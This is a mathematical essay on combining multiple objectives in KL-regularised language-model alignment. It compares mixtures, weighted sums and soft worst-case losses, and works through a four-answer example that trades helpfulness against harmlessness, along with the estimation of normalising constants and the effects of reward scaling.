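*Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) gave a more general version of this result in control theory. It considers a system, such as an arm, that moves through a series of states. Without control, the system moves from state x to a next state x′ with probability p(x′|x). A controller can replace these probabilities with u(x′|x), which adds a cost of KL(u‖p) at each step. Each state also has a running cost ℓ(x), and the state where the movement ends has a final cost f(x).

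Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x until the end. Finding v usually means solving a nonlinear equation, because each step contains a minimum over actions. With the KL price, the formula for one objective solves that minimum exactly, and the function z(x) = exp(−v(x)) satisfies

exp(ℓ(x)) z(x) = Σₓ′ p(x′|x) z(x′).

Todorov calls z the desirability of a state. The equation is linear in z, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Take several problems with the same dynamics and running cost but different final costs fₖ, and define a new problem with the final cost

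f(x) = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(−fₖ(x)).

At the end of the movement, the new problem's z equals Σₖ wₖ zₖ by definition. Linearity extends this sum to every earlier state. Exponentiated values add, and the best controller for the new problem is

u⋆(x′|x) = Σₖ mₖ(x) uₖ⋆(x′|x), with mₖ(x) = wₖzₖ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ(x).

The mixing weights mₖ depend on the state. A component counts for more in states from which it can expect a low cost.

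Todorov illustrates this with a preliminary simulation of a two-jointed arm and two targets that are far apart. The combined controller takes the hand to one target or the other, depending on where the hand starts, and can change targets if something pushes the hand off course. It could not adapt this way if its weights were constant.

With a single step and no running cost, the next state is the output and z at the start is Zₖ. The weights mₖ are then wₖZₖ / Σⱼ wⱼZⱼ, the same shares as in the choose-your-objective problem. So the mixture result for generative models is the one-step case of Todorov's theorem, with each cost divided by its temperature.

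van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carry the theorem over to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Their version assumes that actions have predictable effects and that tasks differ only in the rewards for final states. Writing text meets the first condition, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. With rewards instead of costs, the soft minimum becomes a soft maximum, and van Niekerk and colleagues describe the combination as "OR": if one task is to reach goal A and another is to reach goal B, the combined agent is optimal for reaching A or B. The corresponding "AND" combination, which averages the values of the two tasks, is only approximately optimal.

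As the temperature falls, the weights have less influence on the combined value, which approaches the maximum of the separate values. The weights can still affect what the agent does when options tie. In the four-answer example, A and B both have a lowest cost of zero, so the split between them depends on the weights at every temperature.

Another extension covers controllers that avoid or seek risk. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, replace the KL price with a Rényi divergence, a wider family that includes the KL, and add a risk parameter α. When α is not 1, solutions combine exactly if the new final cost is

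f(x) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σₖ wₖ exp( (α − 1) fₖ(x) ).

At α = 0, the ordinary KL case, the rule for combining costs is the soft minimum. At α = 1 it becomes a plain weighted sum. Above 1, the sign in the exponent changes and the largest cost dominates, so the loss is a soft worst case. The soft minimum therefore results from the usual, risk-neutral KL penalty, and a different penalty leads to a different rule for combining objectives.

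### Sampling text from the mixture

Todorov's theorem also gives an exact token-by-token rule for language models. The state is the text written so far, s. The uncontrolled dynamics are the base model's next-token probabilities, and the final cost is fₖ/λₖ for the complete answer. The desirability zₖ(s) is the expected value of exp(−fₖ/λₖ) when the base model completes s.

Let qₖ(s) be the probability that an answer from component k begins with s. Adding up the Gibbs formula over all completions gives qₖ(s) = p₀(s) zₖ(s)/Zₖ. With wₖ proportional to πₖ/Zₖ, the weights in Todorov's formula become

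mₖ(s) = πₖ qₖ(s) / Σⱼ πⱼ qⱼ(s),

and the probability that the next token is t is

q_mix(t|s) = Σₖ mₖ(s) qₖ(t|s).

The weights start at πₖ. After each token, each weight becomes its old value times the probability its component gave that token, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Components that predicted the text well gain weight. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) gives the same formula for forecasting sequences, where the weights are the Bayesian posterior probabilities of the components.

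Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, prove a corresponding rule for GFlowNets, which build objects such as molecules step by step, and state a similar one for diffusion models. Each component's weight is the probability that it produced the partly finished object. For GFlowNets, they train a classifier to estimate these probabilities. Language models do not need a classifier, because each model assigns a probability to every token in the text so far.

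An easier way to sample from the same distribution is to draw k once at the start, with probability πₖ, and generate the whole response from qₖ. This requires running only one model per response, whereas updating the weights requires running all of them at every token. The updating rule is still useful for describing a single network trained to imitate the mixture. That network must learn the changing weights implicitly, so that after the opening words of a refusal it almost always continues to refuse.

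Constant weights at every token give a different distribution. Suppose the base model generates two tokens, each equally likely to be *a* or *b*. One objective penalises every *b* and the other penalises every *a*. The temperature is set so that q₁ generates *a* 90% of the time and q₂ generates *a* 10% of the time. With π₁ = π₂ = 0.5, the four possible texts have the following probabilities.

| Text | Draw k once, or update the weights | Constant weights of 0.5 |
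|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.41 | 0.25 |

If the first token is *a*, the exact rule raises the weight of q₁ from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next token is *a* with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With constant weights, that probability is 0.5. In this example, constant weights reproduce the base exactly, so the alignment of the two components is lost. The soft-min total is 0.26 for this distribution and zero for the true mixture.

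The gap grows with length. Over ten tokens, the mixture writes *a* every time with probability 0.17, compared with about 0.001 under constant weights. A chatbot using constant weights could similarly waver between refusing and complying within one answer.

Developers use constant weights when they combine language models. The standard method runs every model at each step and averages their next-token probabilities. In *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead pick one model at random for each token, with fixed weights, and sample the token from that model. Their method ran 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than the standard one. They correctly prove that the two methods give the same next-token probabilities for any preceding text. However, both methods use constant weights, so neither samples from a mixture of whole responses.

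*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a paper on prediction and data compression, calls the two schemes a "Bayesian mixture" and an "elementwise mixture". In a Bayesian mixture the weights soon concentrate on the component that best predicts the data, while an elementwise mixture uses the same weights for every symbol.

Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. They treat each model as a distribution over whole strings and describe token-by-token averaging as a biased approximation of the true combination. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities under both to find people who fit both descriptions. They compared the results with GPT-2's probabilities for a single prompt about a favourite physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied the probabilities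 of whole strings, but only 0.090 when they multiplied and rescaled at each token, partly because the token-level method favoured vague completions such as "a great guy".

That test used products, so it does not measure the error that constant weights cause in a mixture. Products are also harder to sample from. Chan and colleagues need an approximate method that follows many partial texts at once, while a mixture of whole responses needs only one random draw before the first token.

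## Calculations: what temperature and preference weights change

A developer using the soft-min loss can choose the mixture weights πₖ, the temperatures λₖ and the outer coefficient β. All of these change how often each answer appears, so they are easy to confuse. The table starts from the mixture worked out above for the risky prompt, with equal weights, both temperatures at 0.1 and β = 1, and changes one setting at a time.

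| Setting | A: helpful but harmful | B: safe refusal | C: safe partial help | D: useless and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Starting mixture | 0.488 | 0.492 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| π₁ = 0.8, π₂ = 0.2 | 0.780 | 0.197 | 0.023 | 0.0001 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | 0.250 | 0.356 | 0.132 | 0.262 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.403 | 0.002 | below 0.0001 |
| β = 2 | 0.418 | 0.514 | 0.060 | 0.007 |

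### Weights, temperatures and the outer coefficient

The weight π₁ sets how often the system draws from q₁, but doesn't change q₁ or q₂. Expected unhelpfulness and expected harmfulness therefore each vary linearly with π₁ between their values under q₁ and q₂. With π₁ = 0.8, expected unhelpfulness falls from about 0.50 to 0.20, and expected harmfulness rises from about 0.49 to 0.79. Answer C has a probability of 2.4% under q₁ and 1.6% under q₂, so its probability under the mixture stays between those values whatever the weights.

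The temperature λₖ sets how far component k moves from the base. When both temperatures are 1, the system still serves each objective half the time, but poorly. For example, q₁ gives A only 38% of the time and D 28%. Raising λ₂ alone to 0.2 changes only q₂, and the mixture then gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.490, 0.460, 0.046 and 0.004.

The outer coefficient β acts on the finished mixture. The optimum is proportional to p₀W^(1/β), where W is the factor by which the mixture multiplies each base probability. Setting β above 1 pulls the result back towards the base, and setting it below 1 exaggerates the mixture's changes. With β = 0.5, W is squared, which raises the ratio of A's factor (2.44) to B's (1.64) from 1.49 to 2.21. This makes A more common than B, although the weights are equal. As β falls towards zero, all the probability goes to A.

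At β = 0.5, the probability of C is 0.2%, which is outside the range for mixtures of q₁ and q₂, so the result is not a mixture of the two optima with any weights. The cross terms created by squaring supply 48% of C's value of W², but squaring reduces C relative to A and B by much more than these terms add.

A developer who wants sharper answers without changing the split should therefore lower the temperatures and leave β at 1. With both temperatures at 0.05, the mixture produces A 49.9% of the time, B 50.0% and C 0.1%.

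### Between the lowest cost and the average

When all objectives share a temperature λ, the soft minimum can be written in the units of the costs. With positive weights wₖ that sum to one, it is

M(x) = −λ log Σₖ wₖ exp(−fₖ(x)/λ).

Let m be the lowest of the costs of x, and let j be an objective that attains it. No term exp(−fₖ/λ) exceeds exp(−m/λ), and the weights sum to one, so the whole sum is at most exp(−m/λ). It is also at least as large as its j-th term, wⱼ exp(−m/λ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by −λ gives

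m ≤ M(x) ≤ m + λ log(1/wⱼ).

As λ falls to zero, the upper bound falls to m, so M tends to the lowest cost. The weights affect only how fast M converges.

For high temperatures, write f̄ = Σₖ wₖfₖ for the weighted average cost. The logarithm is concave, so log Σₖ wₖ exp(−fₖ/λ) is at least −f̄/λ, and M is at most f̄. For a bound in the other direction, assume that no cost is negative. (If some are, add a constant to all of them, which raises M and f̄ by the same amount.) The inequalities log t ≤ t − 1 and exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2, for u ≥ 0, then give

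f̄ − (1/2λ) Σₖ wₖfₖ² ≤ M(x) ≤ f̄.

As λ grows, the gap closes and M tends to the weighted average.

Answer A has costs of 0 and 1. With equal weights, its soft minimum is 0.07 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.38 at 1 and 0.49 at 10. B has the same soft minimum as A at each temperature. C has a cost of 0.3 on both objectives, so its soft minimum is 0.3 at every temperature. Above a temperature of about 0.56, C has the lowest soft minimum of the four answers.

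A program that returned the single output with the lowest soft minimum would therefore switch from A or B to the compromise as the temperature rose. Random sampling does not, because a high temperature also moves the output distribution back toward the base model's. At a temperature of 1, the mixture produces C 13% of the time and D 26% of the time.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) applies this function to training examples instead of objectives. It studies the "tilted" loss (1/t) log of the average of exp(t f), where f is the loss on one example. Setting t = −1/λ gives the soft minimum with equal weights. The paper shows that the tilted loss never decreases as t increases, going from the minimum loss as t → −∞, through the average at t = 0, to the maximum as t → ∞.

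*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) uses the same range to score groups of attempts at programming problems. It trains a language model to split a problem into functions and write each one separately. The training score is a soft maximum of the rewards, which equals minus the soft minimum of the negated rewards. With a plain maximum, an attempt would earn credit only if it were the sole success in its group, and softening the maximum avoids this. The comparison runs on whole programs used temperatures of 0.3 and 0.1.

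### How much each cost counts

Differentiating M with respect to one cost gives

∂M/∂fⱼ = wⱼ exp(−fⱼ/λ) / Σₖ wₖ exp(−fₖ/λ).

These derivatives are positive and sum to one. If an output's cost under every objective rises by 0.01, its soft minimum also rises by 0.01, and each derivative gives the share of that rise due to its objective.

For the loss L, with separate temperatures and with the constants Zₖ held fixed, the corresponding share is

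λⱼ ∂L/∂fⱼ = πⱼqⱼ(x) / q_mix(x).

The share of objective j is the probability that output x came from component j, given that the mixture produced it. In the starting mixture, an answer A almost certainly came from q₁, so the share of harmfulness is 0.00003 and A's harmfulness barely affects its loss. At a temperature of 1, the share rises to 0.25 and harmfulness has a noticeable effect. For C, the shares at a temperature of 0.1 are 0.60 for unhelpfulness and 0.40 for harmfulness.

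Li and colleagues derive the same shares for training examples. With negative t, the examples with the largest losses have the least influence, which is useful when those examples are mislabelled. When the losses belong to different objectives, a serious harm can have little or no effect on training for the same reason.

### Using the worst value in place of Zₖ

In the factor Σₖ exp(−(fₖ − cₖ)/λₖ), Tan and colleagues replace each exact cₖ with the worst value found so far. They also drop the weights πₖ and use the temperatures λₖ to express preferences. They give each output in a batch its own vector of temperatures and spread these vectors evenly over the positive part of a unit sphere, so that the batch covers many trade-offs.

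Suppose the temperatures are 0.1 for unhelpfulness and 0.2 for harmfulness, and the worst value of each cost is 1.

| Answer | Exact equal mixture | With cₖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: helpful but harmful | 0.490 | 0.965 |
| B: a safe refusal | 0.460 | 0.010 |
| C: safe partial help | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| D: useless and harmful | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

The second column is still a mixture of the same q₁ and q₂, but 98.9% of its draws now come from q₁. The share of component k is proportional to exp(cₖ/λₖ)Zₖ, which equals

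E_p₀[ exp( (cₖ − fₖ)/λₖ ) ].

Since cₖ is the worst value, cₖ − fₖ is never negative, and the average grows as λₖ falls. The average here is about 4,516 for unhelpfulness and 48 for harmfulness. Lowering λₖ therefore sharpens component k and also makes the system draw from it more often, so a developer cannot make a component both sharp and rare.

*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), which inspired the loss, avoids this problem by keeping the preference vector and the smoothing parameter separate.

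The unit sphere also requires the squares of the temperatures to sum to one, so with two objectives a balanced preference means a temperature of 0.71 for each. Sampling at that setting would give D 21% of the time in the example. The practical algorithm instead picks the candidate with the highest weight. If all four answers were candidates, it would pick C, because 0.71 is above the switching point of 0.56. Picking the highest-weighted candidate can therefore find compromises that the mixture rarely samples.

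Tan and colleagues rescaled the costs to run from about −1 (best) to 0 (worst). To check how much the constants matter, they gave all objectives the same fixed c and varied it from −1 to 1. This had little effect on the hypervolume, which measures the range of cost combinations that at least one output in the batch matches or beats.

In the four-answer example with temperatures of 0.1 and 0.2, the equivalent change in c moves the share of q₁ from 39% to more than 99.9%. Both findings can hold because the hypervolume measures a whole batch of temperature vectors, some of which favour each objective. It can therefore stay steady even when the shares for any one vector change a lot. The test is good evidence that the constants matter little for covering the trade-offs, but it did not measure whether users get the split they asked for.

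### The scale of a reward

Multiplying a cost and its temperature by the same number doesn't change the exact mixture, because only the ratio fₖ/λₖ appears. Adding a constant to a cost doesn't change it either, as with a single objective. Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, points out that standard energy-based models also ignore an added constant because they choose an option by comparing scores, so their scores can't show whether any option is acceptable. ZeroPoint rules out adding a constant by fixing the score for "no option fits" at zero, but multiplying its other scores and its temperature by the same number still changes nothing. If a developer rescales a cost but not its temperature, qₖ becomes sharper or looser, but its share of the draws stays πₖ.

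With the worst value in place of Zₖ, adding a constant to a cost still has no effect, because cₖ moves by the same amount, but changing the cost's scale does. With both temperatures at 0.1 and both costs running from 0 to 1, q₁ gets 40% of the draws. If the developer regrades harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 2 and leaves the temperatures alone, that share drops to 0.003%, and the system refuses almost every time. The exact equal mixture would barely change, giving A 48.8% of the time, B 50.0% and C 1.3%.

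A single extreme output can also shift the balance. If a new candidate raises the worst unhelpfulness seen so far by 0.1, the odds of drawing from q₁ rise by a factor of 2.72 at a temperature of 0.1. The preferences keep changing during a run because the worst values keep changing.

Methods that add rewards together are sensitive to the rewards' scales too. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its total reward is above or below the group's average. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the larger variance dominates this score. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the score are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

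One experiment compared ordinary GRPO with GRPO on standardised rewards for translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output in plain English scored 0.99 for readability. Over the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With standardised rewards, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the standardised model to the base model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

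*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports the same difficulty in combining yes-or-no checklist items with the unbounded scores of a reward model. Its method also standardises each reward, but uses means and standard deviations fixed in advance, because those computed during training fluctuate sharply early on. A running worst value is updated during training, so it is exposed to such fluctuations.

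Standardising puts rewards in comparable units but does not make the Zₖ equal. Two costs can have the same variance even if the base model often does well on one and almost never on the other.

### Estimating Zₖ

A system that draws k first and then samples from qₖ does not need Zₖ at all. The constant matters when a program has to compute the loss L or reweight the base model's outputs. If the developer already has an exact qₖ, a single output is enough to find it:

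Zₖ = exp(−fₖ(x)/λₖ) · p₀(x)/qₖ(x).

For answer A and q₁, this gives 0.2/0.976, or about 0.205. A trained network only approximates qₖ, so different outputs give different values, and their spread is a rough sign of how far the network is from qₖ.

Without qₖ, one can draw N outputs from the base model and average exp(−fₖ/λₖ), as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does for questions with right-or-wrong rewards. The average is correct in expectation, but −λₖ times its logarithm is a soft minimum over the N sampled outputs, so at low temperatures it depends almost entirely on the best one. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) estimates the same quantity from a small group of answers and notes that the estimate becomes the group's highest reward as the temperature approaches zero.

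The estimate is therefore noisy when good outputs are rare. Suppose one in a thousand outputs from the base model has a cost of 0 on the first objective and the rest have a cost of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the true Z₁ is about 0.00105. A developer who wants an equal split between this objective and a second one, whose constant is known, estimates Z₁ from 100 outputs.

- About 90% of the time, the sample contains no good output. The estimate is 23 times too low, and the first objective gets 96% of the draws.
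- About 9% of the time, it contains exactly one. The estimate is almost ten times too high, and the first objective gets 9% of the draws.

An even split is impossible with a sample of this size, because no count of good outputs gives an estimate close to the true value.

How many samples are enough depends on the distribution of the rewards. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, analyse rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For large N, the standard deviation of the estimate of λ log Z is

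(λ/√N) · √( exp(σ²/λ²) − 1 ).

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, reducing this noise to a reasonable level takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt. The paper rounds this to 10⁴⁰, although e¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁴³.

The variance overstates the difficulty of the task because it gives great weight to rare, enormous values. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in many settings the required number of samples is roughly exp(KL(qₖ‖p₀)), and that far fewer will probably fail. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the largest ones. For the normal rewards above, the divergence is σ²/(2λ²) = 50, so the number falls to about 5 × 10²¹, which is still far too many to draw.

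The sample threshold is much lower when costs are bounded. If a cost lies between 0 and 1, KL(qₖ‖p₀) cannot exceed 1/λₖ, so at a temperature of 0.1 the threshold is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000 samples. The threshold is only about 5 samples for q₁ in the four-answer example and about 600 for the one-in-a-thousand objective. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and drawing that many samples does not guarantee accuracy.

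The spread of the sampled values does not reliably reveal a bad estimate. In the one-in-a-thousand case, 90% of samples contain 100 identical values, so the measured spread is zero exactly when the estimate is 23 times too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this kind of check is unreliable in general, because for any tolerance it is likely to report success by some sample size that does not depend on how hard the problem is.

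They suggest instead measuring the fraction of the sum that comes from its largest term, averaging it over many repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the example the average is about 0.10, so the test correctly rejects samples of 100 outputs. But repeating the sampling 500 times would take 50,000 outputs, which is enough to estimate Z₁ directly to within about 14%.

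Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by changing the reward. They replace each reward with its quantile, the fraction of the base model's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were. With cost defined as one minus the quantile, the constant is exactly

Z = λ(1 − exp(−1/λ)),

which is 0.10 at a temperature of 0.1. They use this for a single reward. Applied to each objective separately, it would make every Zₖ known and remove differences of scale as well.

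Some noise remains because the quantiles are estimated from a sample, but with 100 outputs their standard error is at most 0.05. The larger drawback is that quantiles preserve only the order of the outputs, not the size of the differences between them. If nearly everything the base model produces for a prompt is dangerous, the least dangerous answer still gets a harmfulness cost close to zero.

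## Proofs compared: mixtures, weighted sums and worst-case losses

A developer with several losses usually combines them in a weighted sum or a worst-case loss, which counts only the largest. The soft-min loss is a third option. One formula covers all three and shows exactly how their optimal outputs differ.

### One formula for all three rules

Take positive weights wₖ that add up to one and define

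S_t(x) = (1/t) log Σₖ wₖ exp(t fₖ(x)).

This is the tilted loss of Li and colleagues, applied to objectives instead of training examples. As t increases, the loss moves from the lowest cost, through the weighted sum at t = 0, to the highest cost.

Suppose every objective has the same temperature λ. (If not, divide each cost by its own temperature and set λ to 1.) Now minimise E_q[S_t] + λ KL(q‖p₀). By the theorem for one objective, the optimum is proportional to

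p₀ exp(−S_t/λ) = p₀ [ Σₖ wₖ exp(t fₖ) ]^(−1/(λt)).

The Gibbs formula for objective k says that exp(−fₖ/λ) = Zₖqₖ/p₀. Raising both sides to the power −λt gives exp(t fₖ) = (Zₖqₖ/p₀)^(−λt). Substitute this and write r = −λt. The base then cancels, leaving

q(x) ∝ [ Σₖ wₖ (Zₖ qₖ(x))^r ]^(1/r) ∝ [ Σₖ vₖ qₖ(x)^r ]^(1/r),

where the weights vₖ are proportional to wₖZₖ^r and add up to one. The last expression is a power mean of order r, which includes the familiar averages as special cases.

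| t | r | Combined cost | Optimal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/λ | 1 | soft minimum | arithmetic mean, Σₖ vₖqₖ |
| 0 | 0 | weighted sum | geometric mean, proportional to Πₖ qₖ^vₖ |
| +1/λ | −1 | soft worst case | harmonic mean, proportional to 1 / Σₖ (vₖ/qₖ) |

The top row repeats the mixture result. The weighted-sum result is easy to check directly. Because the weights add up to one, p₀ exp(−Σₖ wₖfₖ/λ) is the product of the factors [p₀ exp(−fₖ/λ)]^wₖ.

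Multiplying q₁ and q₂ directly gives p₀² exp(−(f₁ + f₂)/λ), which counts the base twice. Dividing the product by p₀ corrects this. Wang and colleagues include the base among the models they combine and let the weights take any value, including negative ones. They choose the weights using a small set of prompts for which they have trustworthy rewards.

Amari (2007), in *Integration of Stochastic Models by Minimizing α-Divergence*, introduced this family of averages for combining probability models. The order r corresponds to α = 1 − 2r, so α is −1 for the mixture, 1 for the geometric mean and 3 for the harmonic mean. Nielsen (2008), in *α-centroids and α-barycenters of probability measures*, summarises the main theorem: each average minimises the weighted average of a certain divergence between the qₖ and q. For the mixture this divergence is KL(qₖ‖q), and for the geometric mean it is KL(q‖qₖ).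 For the harmonic mean, the problem comes down to minimising

Σₖ vₖ Σₓ q(x)²/qₖ(x),

which is very large if q often produces an output that any one component almost never produces.

Statisticians who combine experts' forecasts call the mixture a linear opinion pool and the geometric mean a logarithmic opinion pool. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes r as an optimism parameter. A high r favours outputs that at least one component makes likely, and a low r penalises outputs that any component makes unlikely.

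### What happens to the harmful answer

The next table applies the rules to the risky prompt, at a temperature of 0.1 and with equal weights vₖ on the two optima.

| Rule | A: helpful but harmful | B: safe refusal | C: safe partial help | D: useless and harmful | Expected unhelpfulness | Expected harmfulness | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.488 | 0.492 | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.645 |
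| Weighted sum | 0.161 | 0.242 | 0.595 | 0.002 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.963 |
| Soft worst case | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.004 | 0.306 | 0.303 | 2.204 |

Answer C, which does fairly well on both counts, rises from 2% of outputs to 60% and then 99%. Answer A falls from 49% to 16% and then 0.3%. Putting equal weights on the costs instead of the optima changes A's figures to 39%, 16% and 0.4%.

A weighted sum penalises every output for its harmfulness, whereas in a mixture the safety objective affects only the outputs that come from its own component. The mixture's probability of A is π₁q₁(A) + π₂q₂(A), so it cannot fall below π₁q₁(A) = 0.488, however strictly the developer trains q₂. Lowering the safety temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves A at 49% in the mixture. The same change in the geometric mean removes A almost completely, but the model then refuses nearly every time.

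Even if harmful answers have infinite loss on the safety objective, so that q₂ never produces them, the mixture still does because q₁ does. By contrast, the geometric and harmonic means give zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under one of their components.

A similar problem arises when a developer later adds a shared safety cost. Suppose the cost cuts the odds of harmful answers to a tenth. Applying it to the finished mixture lowers A from 49% to 9%. Applying it to q₁ and q₂ before mixing them equally leaves A at 40%, because q₁ still supplies half the outputs and has few alternatives to A. The geometric mean gives 2% in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and Razafindralambo and colleagues list it among the advantages of the logarithmic pool.

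Garipov and colleagues use the harmonic mean because a mixture gives them no way to favour outputs that are likely under both of two models. They derive it by conditioning. Draw an output from an equal mixture, then make two independent random guesses about which model produced it, using the correct probabilities for that output. Keep the output only if the first guess is model 1 and the second is model 2. The outputs that remain have probability proportional to

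q₁(x)q₂(x) / (q₁(x) + q₂(x)),

which is the harmonic mean. An output survives easily only if it could plausibly have come from either model. In the example, about one draw in 200 survives, and nearly all of those are C.

The term "weighted sum" can mislead when it refers to rewards. GFlowNets usually learn to produce outputs with probability proportional to the reward, not to its exponential. *Routing by Reaching* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weighted sum of such rewards therefore gives a mixture. In the notation used here, the paper's rewards correspond to p₀ exp(−fₖ/λ), and adding those is quite different from adding the costs fₖ.

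### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation

Turning several costs into one number is called scalarisation. Tchebycheff scalarisation uses the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result:

maxₖ aₖ(fₖ(x) − zₖ),

where the preferences aₖ add up to one and zₖ is the best possible value of cost k, or slightly below it. This maximum has corners where one cost overtakes another, which slow down gradient-based training. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* replaces it with

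μ log Σₖ exp( aₖ(fₖ(x) − zₖ)/μ ),

where a small μ gives a close approximation. The smooth version is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most μ log n for n objectives. When the costs are convex, the number of training steps needed to get within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε, instead of 1/ε² for the unsmoothed loss.

This work inspired the soft-min loss of Tan and colleagues, who put a minus sign inside the exponential and another in front of the logarithm, which turns a smooth maximum into a smooth minimum. They also measure each cost from its worst value instead of its best.

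In the example, with equal preferences, ideal values of zero and μ = 0.1, the smooth Tchebycheff loss is 0.22 for C, 0.50 for A and B, and 0.57 for D. The soft-min loss instead ranks A first and C third. Smoothing also separates A from D. The plain maximum scores them equally because the largest loss on a single objective is 1 for both, even though A is more helpful. With positive preferences, minimising the smooth loss never selects an output when another is at least as good on every objective and better on one.

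Worst-case losses are usually used because weighted sums can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose C had losses of 0.6 on both objectives instead of 0.3. C would still be on the front, since no other answer beats it on both, but no weighted sum would choose it, because A or B always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Smooth Tchebycheff can choose C, and the paper proves that, under mild conditions and with μ small enough, each point on the front can be reached with some set of preferences. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends the method to reinforcement learning with several rewards. *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization* cites the same weakness of weighted sums as a reason to use the method when aligning chatbots for helpfulness and harmlessness.

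The soft-min loss does not fix this weakness. Written as a function of the costs, L is concave, so it lies below its tangent at every point. Let x* be the output with the lowest L, and let aₖ be the derivative of L with respect to fₖ at x*. For any other output y,

L(x*) ≤ L(y) ≤ L(x*) + Σₖ aₖ( fₖ(y) − fₖ(x*) ).

The sum on the right therefore cannot be negative, so x* also has the lowest weighted sum of costs, with weights aₖ. A program that picks the single output with the lowest soft-min loss can only pick outputs that also minimise some weighted sum. This applies to the first candidate that Tan and colleagues' practical algorithm picks from a pool, but not necessarily to later ones, because the algorithm removes each chosen candidate from the pool.

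Tests on ordinary neural networks show that smoothing the maximum helps. In NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, one network must label objects, estimate depth and predict surface angles. Compared with separate networks for each task, the smooth Tchebycheff loss improved results by an average of 8.5% and an equally weighted sum improved them by 0.9%, while the plain maximum made them 5.7% worse. The paper also cites several studies in which well-tuned weighted sums matched more elaborate methods, so the equal-weight result understates what a weighted sum can do.

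### Why weighted sums give the best averages

The missing part of the front is a problem when the developer must choose a single output, but not when they can choose any distribution and judge it by its expected losses. If C has a loss of 0.6 on both objectives, a model that gives A and B half the time each has an expected loss of 0.5 on both, which is lower than if it always gave C.

For any target averages, the smallest possible KL divergence from the base belongs to a distribution of the form

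q_θ(x) = p₀(x) exp( −Σₖ θₖfₖ(x) ) / Z_θ.

This is the base reweighted by a weighted sum of the costs. Dymetman gives a short proof. Let q be any distribution with the same expected costs as q_θ. Then

KL(q‖p₀) = KL(q‖q_θ) + E_q[ log(q_θ/p₀) ].

The logarithm in the last term equals −Σₖ θₖfₖ(x) − log Z_θ, so its average depends on q only through the expected costs. Since q and q_θ have the same expected costs, we can take the average under q_θ instead, which gives KL(q_θ‖p₀). Therefore

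KL(q‖p₀) = KL(q‖q_θ) + KL(q_θ‖p₀).

Any distribution other than q_θ pays an extra KL(q‖q_θ) for the same averages.

The mixture in the example has expected costs of 0.498 and 0.494 and a KL divergence of 0.645. Setting θ₁ to about 1.90 and θ₂ to about 1.51 gives the same expected costs at a KL divergence of 0.287. A developer could therefore lower the expected costs and still have a lower KL divergence than the mixture's. An equally weighted sum at λ = 1/6 is better than the mixture on all three measures, with expected costs of 0.492 and 0.375 and a KL divergence of 0.558.

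If every output is perfect on one objective and as bad as possible on the other, L takes only two values, and a weighted sum of the costs can reproduce it up to a constant. The mixture is then one of the distributions q_θ, so it loses nothing compared with them. It does worse when the base can produce compromises such as C, or failures such as D, because L is not proportional to a weighted sum of the costs for these outputs.

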